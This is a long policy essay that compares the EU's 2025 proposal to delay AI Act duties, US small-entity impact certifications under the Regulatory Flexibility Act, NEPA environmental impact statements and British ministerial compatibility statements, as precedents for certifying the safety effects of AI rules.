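In November 2025, before most of the Act applied, the European Commission proposed amending it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the arrival of standards and other guidance, with a final deadline, delaying the duties by up to 16 months for many systems. The European Commission (2025) said the whole package, which also covered data and cybersecurity law, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

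The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment for the AI proposal. It argued that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, because consumer groups and some standards bodies opposed a delay while many companies wanted more time. The Commission could at least have compared delays of different lengths with no delay.

Instead, staff estimated the savings from five changes, which came to between €297 million and €433 million a year.

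| Change | Main assumption | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure AI literacy | Up to €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies that use AI | €222.75 million |
| High-risk duties start later | Costs would be 34 percent higher without standards | €68–204 million |
| The EU's AI Office takes over some national supervision | 62 fewer staff | €3.7 million |
| Mid-sized companies get simpler paperwork | €2,000 for each of 1,250 companies | €2.5 million |
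| Providers need not register systems they consider exempt | €100 for each of 1,485 companies | €148,500 |

The 34 percent comes from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI. The survey drew 44 responses, but the percentages for this question are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered it. A fifth of those who answered expected costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The rest gave no figure. The average is exactly 34 percent if the three groups are counted as 80, 65 and 35 percent and the companies that gave no figure are counted as zero. Without those companies, the average would be about 57 percent, and the saving would be €113 million to €340 million.

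Staff may therefore have underestimated how much the delay saves companies each year. But they also listed the saving as recurring, although it ends once the standards exist and the duties apply.

The staff wrote briefly that they did not expect the Act's impact on safety to change, because the amendments would not affect which systems it covered or what it required of them. They did not account for the 16-month delay to the high-risk duties. If those duties prevent some injuries each year, as the Commission believed in 2021, the delay gives up 16 months of that protection.

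Staff seem to have noticed the problem elsewhere. They wrote that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, and judged this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. They also wrote that the delay could slightly postpone the benefits to society, but did not explain why safety would be different. In the proposal itself, published the same day, the Commission said it did not expect any change in the Act's impact on fundamental rights.

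The staff in effect used two baselines. They calculated savings by comparing the delay with duties that began on schedule without standards, but they judged safety only by whether the duties would eventually be the same. If they had used one baseline for both, they would have had to ask how much protection the duties would have given in those 16 months. The answer might have been very little, since companies without standards may not have known how to comply. That would have been a respectable argument for delay, and staff could have made it openly.

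In *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, criticised the Commission for counting savings but considering no negative impacts. It argued that the Commission should have considered the risk the delay posed to individuals. The Centre is right about safety, but its overall criticism goes too far, given what Commission staff wrote about rights.

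The Centre gives the register as an example. Under the original Act, a company that considered its system exempt from the high-risk rules still had to enter it in a public database, where regulators could find it. Staff estimated that ending this requirement would save €148,500 a year across the whole EU. They also estimated that a national official costs €60,000 a year, so the saving would be wiped out if regulators needed three more people to find systems that companies had wrongly treated as exempt.

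The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Adding, delaying and removing duties

The Commission analysed the high-risk duties much more closely when it proposed them than when it proposed to delay them. It compared five possible regimes in 2021, as Frontier Economics noted, but none in 2025. The literacy duty, by contrast, had no Commission assessment even when Parliament and the Council added it. When the Commission later proposed to drop the duty, its staff estimated what companies would save and asserted that the duty was not achieving its objective, but they did not estimate how many mistakes better-trained employees might have avoided. The Commission did not quantify the duty's benefit to the public at either point.

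EU law offers some protection against one-sided analysis. Under the Commission's own guidance, staff should weigh cost savings against indirect costs and lost benefits, as the Jacques Delors Centre points out. The EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal impact assessment, but it has ruled that legislators must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The EU Ombudsman has made a preliminary finding of maladministration over how the Commission prepared a similar package on sustainability rules. The AI amendments still became law, though a court could have to consider whether the evidence for them was sufficient.

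In the United States the imbalance is greater. The Commerce Department had to estimate the paperwork burden and certify the effect on small entities before it could ask a few large companies for their test results. A president can revoke the order behind such a rule without any such analysis. If the agency then lets the proposal lapse, it doesn't have to analyse the effects either, because there is no rule to analyse. This is the gap Livermore described.

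Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws, would also fall outside these duties. The Regulatory Flexibility Act binds only agencies, so Congress could displace the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois without anyone certifying the effect on small businesses or safety. A fair assessment of pre-emption would have to compare developers' federal duties with the state duties they replaced, and estimate how much each changes what developers do.

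New York may provide an earlier test of how regulators describe an AI rule's expected effects. If the state's new office proposes rules under the RAISE Act, the State Administrative Procedure Act will generally require it to publish a regulatory impact statement that covers benefits as well as costs. The office could meet that requirement with a paragraph on the importance of transparency, or it could state which failures it expects the rule to catch and how anyone could later check whether it did.

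## How does economic impact certification work, and what has it produced?

Since 1981, the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required US federal agencies to consider how their rules will affect "small entities", meaning small businesses, small local governments and small non-profit organisations. Agencies have certified thousands of rules under the Act, and their record shows what can happen when officials vouch for a prediction. The certifications concern money rather than safety, but the Act provides for most of what a rule statement would need, including a fixed proposition, a factual basis, a signer and court review.

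### Analyse or certify

The Act gives a special role to the Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration (SBA) that speaks for small businesses inside the government. Under the text of the law in SBA Office of Advocacy's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, an agency has to settle up to three things:

1. Whether it must publish a proposed rule and invite comments. If it can go straight to a final rule, the duty to analyse does not apply.
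2. Whether the rule will have a "significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". An agency whose head certifies that it will not publishes the certification with its factual basis and can stop there.
3. How to reduce the impact, if the head does not certify. The agency publishes an initial analysis with the proposed rule, invites comments, and publishes a final analysis with the final rule.

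The initial analysis must describe the small entities the rule covers, what they will have to do, and any significant alternatives, such as later deadlines or an exemption. In its final analysis, the agency answers the comments and explains why it rejected the other alternatives. It does not have to choose the one that costs small entities least. The agency can also switch between analysis and certification from one stage to the next, for instance by analysing the proposed rule and then certifying the final one.

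Certifying under the Act therefore exempts an official from the analysis, which is required when the official expects a large impact. If a safety law worked the same way, an official could repeal a safeguard without studying the effects by certifying that the repeal would not significantly affect safety.

### What an agency saves by certifying

A certification removes other duties besides the analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *The Regulatory Flexibility Act* (2011) lists duties that depend on the same finding.

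| Duty | If the agency certifies | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Initial and final analyses | Not required | Required |
| Plain guide to compliance for small entities | Not required | Required with the final rule |
| Small-business review panel (three agencies only) | Not required | Required before the initial analysis |

Some agencies also use their past analyses to decide which old rules to review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau convene panels to collect advice from small entities. Each panel includes officials from the agency, the White House and the Office of Advocacy, and reports within 60 days.

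Congress added the guides and panels in 1996. In 2000 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the EPA had certified virtually all of its rules since then, a substantially higher rate than before. An agency avoiding the new duties would be expected to do this, though the timing alone does not prove the motive. GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, an audit published in April 2025, found that the EPA still certified every significant rule that had a proposal and was finalised in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

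An agency can also avoid the analysis legitimately, by exempting small firms from a rule or giving them a cheaper way to comply. The certification may then be true, and the Act will have achieved its purpose without any published analysis. To outsiders, this looks the same as a certification from an agency that never examined the question.

### "Significant" and "substantial"

The Act does not define "significant economic impact" or "substantial number". GAO has complained about this since 1991 and has repeatedly asked Congress to define the terms or let another body do so. The Office of Advocacy long disagreed, arguing that no single definition could fit every industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, which quotes that argument, the Office's examples of a significant impact ranged from $500 in compliance costs to a 2 percent fall in revenue for an industry with a 3 percent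 profit margin.

The threshold an agency chooses can decide whether a rule's impact counts as significant. The Office of Advocacy's guide suggests that an impact could be significant if it exceeds 10 percent of profits or 1 percent of revenue. The Department of Health and Human Services routinely uses 3 to 5 percent of revenue, according to *Unlawful Disregard for Small Business Regulatory Burdens* (Mulligan, 2026), a report by the head of the Office of Advocacy. Suppose a rule costs typical small clinics $15,000 a year, and each has $1 million in revenue and $50,000 in profit. The cost is 1.5 percent of revenue and 30 percent of profit, which exceeds both of the guide's thresholds, but the department could certify that the impact is not significant.

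An agency could choose its own threshold for each rule and state it in the certification. That would let readers check the claim and keep the agency's flexibility to account for differences between industries, which the Office of Advocacy was right to raise.

Agencies also disagree about which effects count. The EPA told GAO that "significant" refers only to harmful impacts, and only to those on entities the rule directly regulates. Under the guide, the word covers both benefits and harms, and the guide recommends considering indirect effects too, although the Act does not require this. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has been inconsistent about positive impacts. It certified one rule that would have a "positive revenue impact" on small entities, but prepared a full analysis for another because the positive impact was "significant".

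A narrow reading of this kind would defeat the purpose of a safety-impact statement. A frontier AI rule directly regulates a handful of developers, but the people it is supposed to protect are all third parties, and a statement that covered only the developers would leave those people out.

### A factual basis, and a court to check it

For the Act's first 15 years, courts could not review whether agencies had complied with it. In 1995 testimony, also titled *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, GAO told Congress that compliance had varied widely. The SBA had repeatedly faulted the Internal Revenue Service, which considered many of its rules to be only interpretations of the law and therefore outside the Act.

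The 1996 amendments required an agency that certified to give the public the factual basis, instead of "a succinct statement explaining the reasons". They also let a small entity harmed by a rule challenge the certification in court, normally within one year of the final rule under the U.S. Code. A court can send the rule back to the agency or delay its enforcement against small entities. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Statement of Actions Taken in Response to GAO Report Number GAO-25-106950* (2025) cites *Southern Offshore Fishing Association v. Daley*, a 1998 Florida case over fishing rules, as one where the court sent a rule back for lack of a truthful certification.

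These remedies apply to the rule rather than to the official who signed the certification. They also depend on a plaintiff who can show harm. A fishing business can show a court what a quota costs it, but a member of the public who objected to a careless safety certification might struggle to show that a slightly higher chance of disaster had harmed anyone in particular.

### GAO's audit

The House Committee on Small Business asked GAO to review how agencies were applying the Act. GAO started with all 283 significant final rules from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, a category that includes rules with a large annual effect on the economy. The Act applied to 195 of them because agencies had published proposals for those rules. Agencies certified 142 of the 195 proposed rules (73 percent) and prepared the initial analysis required by law for the other 53.

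GAO then read the 55 certifications from four agencies that issue many significant rules (CMS, the EPA, the Department of Energy and the SBA) and sorted them by the reason given.

| Reason for certifying | Certifications |
|---|---|
| Some impact on small entities, but not significant or not on a substantial number | 32 |
| No impact on small entities | 10 |
| No economic impact at all | 8 |
| Beneficial impact | 5 |

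Judgement matters most in the largest group. In one case, the EPA found that a rule on reporting asbestos would affect 14 small businesses and cost 12 of them less than 1 percent of their revenue. Because the agency gives these numbers, anyone who thinks the higher costs for the other two matter can object.

Most of the certifications met the law's formal requirements. All 55 included a factual basis, 53 came from the head of the agency, and 52 used the right wording. But for six rules, the language was so unclear that it was hard to tell whether the agency was certifying at all. In one, the SBA wrote only that it did "not believe the impact would be significant", and the auditors had to ask officials whether that was a certification.

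GAO excluded the 18 certifications that claimed no impact on small entities or no economic impact, and examined the content of the remaining 37 more closely. Of these, 27 did not define a "substantial number" of small entities, and 13 did not define a "significant impact." Nine gave no source for their data on economic impact. Thirty did not cover indirect effects, and 11 did not cover benefits.

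If an official certifies that an impact falls below a threshold without saying what the threshold is, nobody can prove the certification false. Certifying "no significant catastrophic risk" without defining it has the same weakness. The problem arose in economic certification even though impacts there are measured in dollars and agencies have had decades of practice.

Some of the information existed but was hard to find. The EPA put six of its 13 cost estimates in supporting documents rather than in the published notice, and the file for a rule can hold hundreds of documents. A reader would have had to read all 342 pages of one CMS proposal to find everything in it about small entities.

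GAO partly blamed the agencies' internal procedures. Three of the four agencies had procedures dating from 2003 or 2006, and the SBA had none specific to the Act. GAO also faulted the training that the Office of Advocacy is supposed to provide. By 2023 the office had never trained 87 of the 181 agencies that make rules, though it said most of the 87 do not regulate small entities. Between 2019 and 2023 the office found deficiencies in the analyses of 41 agencies but trained only 15 of them. The EPA received 35 critical letters in that period and no training. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the AI reporting rule in 2024, also received no training in those years.

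The office's target of training 100 officials a year had become easy to meet. The office met it every year, but a single agency sometimes sent 50 or more people to one session, so in some years it could have reached the target by training staff from just two agencies.

The four agencies in the audit are not a random sample, although they account for 39 percent of the certified rules. More importantly, the auditors checked what the certifications contained but did not check whether the predictions were right.

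### The Office of Advocacy's count

In January 2026 the head of the Office of Advocacy, Casey Mulligan, published a much harsher assessment. Mulligan collected all 12,025 final rules from the Biden administration and used AI to classify them by what agencies wrote about the Act. Agencies certified 6,217 rules, claimed an exemption for 2,066, and did not mention the Act in 3,165. Only 577, under 5 percent, came with an analysis of the effects on small entities.

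Mulligan accepts that this low figure proves little, since many rules are routine and have no effect on small businesses. His main evidence comes from 419 "major" rules, most of which agencies expected to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. Agencies had certified 204 of these and claimed an exemption for 64, together almost two-thirds of the total. He argues that a rule important enough to be major almost certainly has a significant effect on small businesses, which produce almost half of the country's output.

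The two-thirds figure combines certifications with exemption claims, which involve no certification and may well be correct. Agencies certified 58 percent of the major rules that they either certified or analysed. This is lower than the 73 percent in GAO's audit, which covered a different set of rules.

A rule can be major without affecting small entities. Mulligan's ranking of agencies by how many major rules they certified leaves out 25 rules from three agencies because they tend to deal with government-backed mortgage companies, veterans' benefits, or individuals and states. Those 25 still seem to be among the 204. He also notes that Congress later struck down 16 Biden-era rules that discussed the Act, and that agencies had certified nine of them and claimed an exemption for three. One of the nine was a rule on overdraft lending by, in the words of its title, "Very Large Financial Institutions".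 Congress may have had good reasons to reject that rule, but its effect on small banks was probably not the main one.

He also weighted rules by how often people viewed them on the Federal Register's website. Rules with no analysis of small entities received 83 percent of the views, but nearly half of those views were of rules that claimed an exemption or never mentioned the Act. Page views also track a rule's controversy better than its cost.

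### "Baseless" and "fictional" certifications

Mulligan calls a certification "baseless" if it lacks a numerical estimate of how many small entities the rule affects, or of the typical cost to each, and "fictional" if its stated basis is untrue, often because the agency contradicts it elsewhere in the same rule.

The AI classification measured only baseless certifications. It found them for 60 of the 204 certified major rules and about 70 percent of the certified lesser rules, excluding some high-volume aviation notices. The evidence for fictional certifications is 50 chosen examples, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

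Some of the examples are persuasive. The Department of Agriculture, for instance, certified a rule on food packages for low-income mothers and young children even though nearly 90 percent of the shops in the programme were small entities. Elsewhere in the rule, the department estimated at least 1.67 million hours of compliance work and said that about 150 small shops might leave the programme. Perhaps 150 was too few to be "substantial", but the department should have had to argue that.

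Others depend on how one reads the law. The Department of Energy certified efficiency standards for a type of gas water heater partly because no small American company made them. Mulligan objects that small firms import, install and repair the heaters. Both statements can be true, because the department was describing the companies it regulated and Mulligan was describing everyone who would feel the effects.

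He also criticises agencies for judging each rule alone. If 50 rules each cost a small business 2 percent of its revenue, none reaches a 3 percent threshold, but together they take all of it. The example is extreme, but the logic is sound, and it would also apply to a regulator who certified 50 separate relaxations of a safety standard as insignificant.

### Where the $200 billion to $600 billion comes from

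Mulligan estimates that falsely certified rules would have cost small entities between $200 billion and $600 billion, in present value, if later deregulation had not intervened. The figure rests on nine rules:

- four rules, on medical debt, nursing-home staffing, protected waters and chemical risks, at about $50 billion in total;
- three EPA rules on vehicle emissions, at $60 billion to $400 billion;
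- two rules on when one company counts as the joint employer of another's workers, at more than $100 billion.

Nearly all of the range comes from the vehicle rules. The lower figure reflects higher vehicle prices. The EPA had accepted that prices would rise by more than $2,000 on average, and 14 million sole proprietors own at least one vehicle, most of them two or more. An extra $2,000 on two vehicles per owner would come to $56 billion. The upper figure adds the work and sales that businesses would lose if they could not get or afford the vehicles they wanted.

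These costs are real if the forecasts are right, but they are indirect because they fall on vehicle buyers rather than the companies that the rules regulate. GAO and the EPA both say the Act does not require agencies to analyse indirect effects. At the top of the range, the vehicle rules make up about two-thirds of the total, so a large part of the headline figure measures costs that agencies left out under a disputed reading of the law, not costs they lied about.

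The estimate also changed quickly. In October 2025 the SBA Office of Advocacy estimated the cost as "at least $100 billion". At that time it counted one of the joint-employer rules among five rules that together cost at least $50 billion. Three months later, the estimate for the two joint-employer rules alone was more than $100 billion. The October figures were minimums, so both estimates can be correct. But if a certification had relied on either number, its signer would have had to explain the difference.

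Mulligan addressed his report to President Trump and leaders in Congress, and it covers only the rules of Trump's predecessor. He calls some certifications "Orwellian". He regards all of his examples as adding burdens, and none is deregulatory. He explains that the Act is less clear about what analysis an agency owes when it reduces costs. This is a fair legal point, but his office's guide tells agencies to consider benefits as well as harms. His report therefore cannot show whether agencies certify more honestly when removing rules. However, GAO's findings since 1991 suggest that weak certifications predate any recent administration.

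### Why GAO and the Office of Advocacy disagree

Both bodies found that agencies certify most of the important rules the Act covers, but that many certifications lack information a reader would need. They disagree about whether these omissions break the law.

| | GAO | Mulligan |
|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | 283 significant rules, two fiscal years | All 12,025 Biden-era final rules |
| Method | Auditors read 55 certifications from four agencies | AI classified every rule; 50 chosen examples |
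| Test of a factual basis | The agency published a statement of its facts or reasoning | Two numerical estimates, both true |
| Verdict | Generally lawful, often incomplete | Widely unlawful |

GAO reasons that the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires a factual basis but does not list what it must contain, and that the SBA Office of Advocacy's guide is not binding, so an agency can ignore parts of the guide and still comply. The Office of Advocacy accuses GAO of "whitewashing". It replies that a false statement cannot be a factual basis, and that Congress must have intended a change when it replaced the requirement to give "reasons" with a requirement to give facts in 1996.

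The Office of Advocacy is right that a false statement cannot satisfy the law, since otherwise the 1996 amendment would have achieved nothing. But Mulligan goes further, saying that a certification without two numbers has no basis. The Act lets an agency describe effects in general terms in a full analysis if numbers are not practicable or reliable. It would be odd if certification, which is meant to be shorter, required numbers that a full analysis can omit.

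The same dispute could arise over safety-impact statements. If the law requires only "a factual basis", an auditor may pass any statement that has a paragraph under the right heading. If it requires numbers, officials may be unable to sign honestly, or may make the numbers up. The law could instead require the signer to state the threshold, the evidence and the main assumptions, with numbers where they exist.

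Neither body compared the certified predictions with what later happened to small businesses, so their two reports do not show how many predictions were wrong, even after more than 40 years of certifications.

### The airport rule

One certification failed when it was properly tested through public comment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed that many airports adopt a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. It certified that the proposal would not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities, but also asked for comments on their compliance costs. Many commenters described extra burdens on small airports. According to GAO, the agency then did a full final analysis and changed the rule to cover fewer small airports.

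The final rule, FAA's *Airport Safety Management System* (2023), covers about 265 airports, which handle over 90 percent of US airline passengers. The agency concluded that the rule would have a significant impact on a substantial number of small entities after all. It also added a waiver for airports that are covered only because they receive international flights, if none of their tenants has to run its own safety management system.

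The certification was wrong, but publishing it with a request for evidence gave people a chance to correct it. It helped that the small airports knew their own costs and had a reason to speak up. People whom a rule would protect from a rare disaster are in a weaker position, because they do not know they are the ones it would protect and few of them will read a proposed rule.

The FAA also knew more about the costs than about the safety benefits. Airports that had tried the system in a pilot programme reported that they had become better at spotting and reducing hazards. But the FAA acknowledged that it had not evaluated their safety records from before they joined, so it had no baseline for measuring improvement. It still concluded that the benefits justified the costs. That may be right, and international practice and expert opinion supported it. But even for a safety rule, an agency with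 long experience of counting accidents scrutinised small airports' costs more closely than the safety benefits.

### Are full analyses any better?

One remedy for weak certifications is to require the full analysis every time. GAO also examined 20 rules for which CMS, the Department of Energy and the SBA had done that analysis. All 20 initial analyses described the affected small entities and estimated their number, and 16 described alternatives. Only 11 identified other federal rules that might overlap or conflict. The full analyses gave readers more to dispute than the certifications did, but none of the 20 considered indirect effects, which were also the certifications' largest omission.

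Economists have studied the wider cost-benefit analyses that agencies prepare for their most expensive rules. Hahn and Tetlock (2008), in *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, concluded that official analyses in the United States and the EU often fell short of widely accepted guidelines. Ellig, McLaughlin and Morrall (2013), in *Continuity, Change, and Priorities*, compared the analyses behind economically significant rules that US agencies proposed from 2008 to 2010 and found that the quality of analysis was generally low but varied widely.

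They also found that more conservative agencies tended to produce better analysis under President Obama, and more liberal ones under President Bush. Their explanation was that an agency close to an administration's priorities can get its rules through with weaker analysis. If so, an AI rule or repeal that a president badly wants may come with the least careful statement of its effects.

Careful analysis can still be wrong. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared cost forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, however, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were often accurate, and those that were wrong were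 too low about as often as too high, so the overestimates of total cost don't establish that regulation is cheaper than agencies expect.

The totals were too high largely because the rules did less than the agencies had predicted. Agencies misjudged what companies would have done without the rules, and some companies did not comply. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to install a $1 million filter because of its rule, but 20 would have installed one anyway and another 20 ignore the rule. Each filter costs what the agency predicted, yet the rule costs $60 million instead of $100 million. It also removes only about 60 percent as much pollution as the agency predicted.

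This is the most useful result for safety-impact statements, because they have the same two sources of error. An official who overestimates how much a frontier AI rule will change developers' behaviour will overestimate both its costs and its safety benefits. If the rule later turns out to be cheaper than expected, it may also have improved safety less than expected.

There is less evidence that analysis changes decisions. Hahn and Tetlock called the link tenuous. It is also hard to observe, because officials may drop a bad option before they publish anything, or write the analysis after deciding. In 13 of the 20 final analyses that GAO read, the agency described steps it had taken to reduce the impact on small entities, but an agency could list an exemption it had planned from the start. The airport rule is stronger evidence because the FAA had published its earlier view, so readers could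 see it change.

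## Have required statements on the environment and on rights changed decisions?

Legislatures have required officials to state in writing how their decisions would affect the environment or people's rights. These statements are closer precedents for a safety-impact statement than small-entity certifications are, because a lower chance of disaster, like a healthy river or a fair trial, has no market price.

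The oldest required statements come from the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in January 1970. Over the next decade 75 federal agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements, according to the political scientist Paul Culhane in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), a volume of conference papers. More than two dozen American states copied the procedure, as did Canada and most of the European Community.

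### How an environmental impact statement works

NEPA requires a statement when a federal agency proposes a major action that would significantly affect the quality of the human environment. The duty also covers certain infrastructure that the government only funds or approves, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

An agency that is unsure whether the effects would be significant can first write a shorter environmental assessment. If it concludes that they would not be significant, it publishes a "finding of no significant impact" and skips the full statement. As with small-entity certification, how much analysis the agency must do depends on whether the effects count as "significant."

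For a full statement, the agency publishes a draft that describes the proposal, its likely effects and the feasible alternatives, including doing nothing. The public and other agencies comment, and the agency considers their comments in the final version. It can then choose the most harmful option if no other law forbids it. Opponents can sue, but a judge reviews how the agency studied the effects, not whether it chose well.

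This procedure has always handled unlikely disasters awkwardly. In the same conference volume, Hunsaker and Lee describe federal regulations from 1978 that required agencies lacking essential information to analyze the worst case and estimate its probability. One appeals court ruled that an agency could not leave out the worst case merely because it was improbable. Another allowed an agency to find "no significant impact" even though its assessment had identified a significant impact from a remote event. If courts read an AI safety law the same way, an official might have to describe a catastrophe but could then sign a statement that it was too remote to be significant.

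### Courts and the White House loosen the duty

In May 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA statements much harder to challenge. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, and a lower court had faulted it for saying too little about the drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0. They held that courts owe agencies substantial deference and that the Board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The opinion calls NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025).

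The Court also recognised that a judge does not always have to suspend a project while the agency repairs a faulty statement, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out. This weakens the main sanction, which was delay.

Lawyers disagree about how much the Court changed. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the Court cut NEPA back under the guise of a course correction. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* supports the decision because, in its view, lower courts had turned a duty to write a report into a tool for obstructing large projects. It adds that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a NEPA challenger. Both accounts imply that the lower courts had given the statements much of their force.

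The limit on "separate" projects would matter a great deal for AI. If an agency relaxed a rule on the release of model weights, it could, by analogy with the railway, leave out of its statement what third parties did with the weights, although their misuse is most of the danger. A legislature that wanted the statement to cover that misuse would have to say so in the statute.

In 2023 Congress also limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years of work. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded the regulations that federal agencies had followed since 1978, leaving each agency to rely on its own.

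### Were the forecasts accurate?

Culhane and his colleagues, whose study also appeared as a book (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987), examined whether American statements had predicted the right effects. They drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 of the projects to visit, including dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing developments. The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability. Forecasts that explicitly called an effect insignificant outnumbered those that called one moderate or high by seven to one.

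The team then compared 239 forecasts with what had happened, using agency records and 120 interviews. Grouped by how well they matched, the results were:

| Match between forecast and outcome | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Not contradicted, mostly because the forecast was vague or predicted no effect | 85 | 36% |
| Doubtful: too high, too low, disputed or no visible effect | 65 | 27% |
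| Plainly wrong, or harm that the agency missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Culhane called the forecasts "not inaccurate". That is fairer than calling them accurate, because some were consistent with almost any outcome. For example, enrolment was falling in St. Paul, Minnesota, when the federal housing department predicted that schools there would have room for the children from a new housing development.

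The same department asserted that there was "no possibility" that bullets from a firing range would reach a new suburb in Virginia. In April 1983, a few dozen stray rounds from a military police unit hit several houses and yards there. A forecast of "unlikely" would have been more honest, and nobody could have proved it wrong.

Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, avoided vagueness by keeping only predictions that were numerical, important and testable. Buckley had reviewed 181 statements, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's Assessing the Assessments*. The predictions' average accuracy was 44 percent. It was 33 percent where the damage was worse than predicted and 53 percent where it was as predicted or milder. This is the most worrying of the audits for safety, because the predictions were least accurate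 where someone relying on them would have been hurt.

British forecasts look better, but many could not be checked. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 projects and could check only 488. They judged 79 percent of those to be accurate or nearly so, which is 44 percent of all the predictions.

Peter Duinker argued in the Environment Canada volume that a quantitative forecast that proves wrong is better than a qualitative one that can't be tested. Culhane disagreed. He argued that Congress wanted agencies to think about consequences and face outside scrutiny, not to supply evaluators with data, and he considered the school forecast vague but sensible. He is right about planning documents, but the signer of a certification vouches for its claim, and the public can't hold the signer to a claim that no outcome could contradict.

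Before the second reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened, regulators estimated that a large loss-of-coolant accident would expose the surrounding population to a total of 1,100 person-rem of radiation (the sum of everyone's individual doses). Hunsaker and Lee report that after the 1979 accident, several groups estimated the actual dose at between 300 and 3,500 person-rem, with an average of 1,900. Regulators had got the size of the harm roughly right. Engineers knew what a reactor contained and how radiation spreads. But regulators had modelled a large break, whereas in the real accident a valve stuck open and operators turned off the cooling pumps. We cannot tell from one accident whether anyone had its probability right.

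### Did agencies choose differently?

A statement could improve a decision even if its forecasts were poor. Culhane offers three explanations of how NEPA might have improved decisions. Scientific analysis might have improved officials' choices. The need to write statements might have led some agencies to hire their first environmental specialists. Or publication might have exposed agencies to criticism from the public and other parts of government. His audit gives little support to the scientific explanation, because so few forecasts were precise enough to use in calculations. He favours the explanation based on outside criticism, though he also accepts another scholar's conclusion that NEPA made federal bureaucracies think.

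The audit's best evidence that statements influenced agencies comes from promises to reduce harm, such as limits on blasting near homes. The team checked 35 of these promises and rated 22 as closely matching what the agency did, a better record than for any other kind of forecast. When the Army Corps of Engineers blasted rock near oil tanks in Massachusetts, it hired a consultant to measure the vibration, as it had promised, and nearly every blast stayed below half the agreed limit. These forecasts are easier to get right because an agency controls whether it keeps its promises, and some of the measures would have happened without a statement. But publishing the limit let outsiders check whether the Corps kept to it.

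Practitioners were less impressed. Webster and Fittipaldi, writing about the US Army in the 1990s, observed that people saw NEPA as an administrative hurdle. Webster and Fittipaldi thought a three-quarters complete answer could be invaluable early in a decision, while a complete one afterwards was worthless. In the same volume, Barry Sadler, who directed an international study of environmental assessment, wrote that it fell short because developers treated it as a formality and governments did not link it closely enough to project design.

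None of this work compares similar projects with and without a statement, so we don't know how much NEPA has changed decisions. The audits provide much more evidence on whether officials foresaw harm than on whether they avoided it.

### British ministers' statements

In Britain, section 19 of the Human Rights Act 1998 requires the minister in charge of a bill to make a written statement in their own name before the bill's second reading (the first full debate) in each House of Parliament. The minister must state that "in his view the provisions of the Bill are compatible with the Convention rights", meaning rights that the Act takes from the European Convention on Human Rights. A minister who cannot state this must say so and add that the government wants the House to proceed anyway. The section does not require reasons, though departments now usually publish a memorandum that gives them.

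Ministers have rarely declined to state that a bill is compatible with human rights, and they have still gone ahead with bills after declining. In 2002 the culture secretary, Tessa Jowell, could not make that statement about a broadcasting bill because it kept a ban on political advertising. Parliament passed the bill, and British judges upheld the ban. The European Court of Human Rights later upheld it too, by nine votes to eight. In December 2023 the home secretary, James Cleverly, could not make the statement about the bill to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, which became law the following April.

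A favourable statement has not been a reliable guide to whether a bill is compatible with the Convention either. David Blunkett declared the 2001 anti-terrorism bill compatible after the government formally suspended part of the Convention to allow for it. In 2004 Britain's highest court held that the bill's power to detain foreign suspects without trial was incompatible. Parliament replaced the power, but the Human Rights Act has no penalty for a minister whose statement is wrong. Lord Hope, one of the country's most senior judges, had already described such statements as "no more than expressions of opinion by the minister".

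Section 20 of the Environment Act 2021 follows the same pattern for bills that contain environmental law. The minister must state that, in his or her view, the bill will not reduce the level of environmental protection under existing environmental law, or say that he or she cannot make that statement but the government wishes to proceed anyway.

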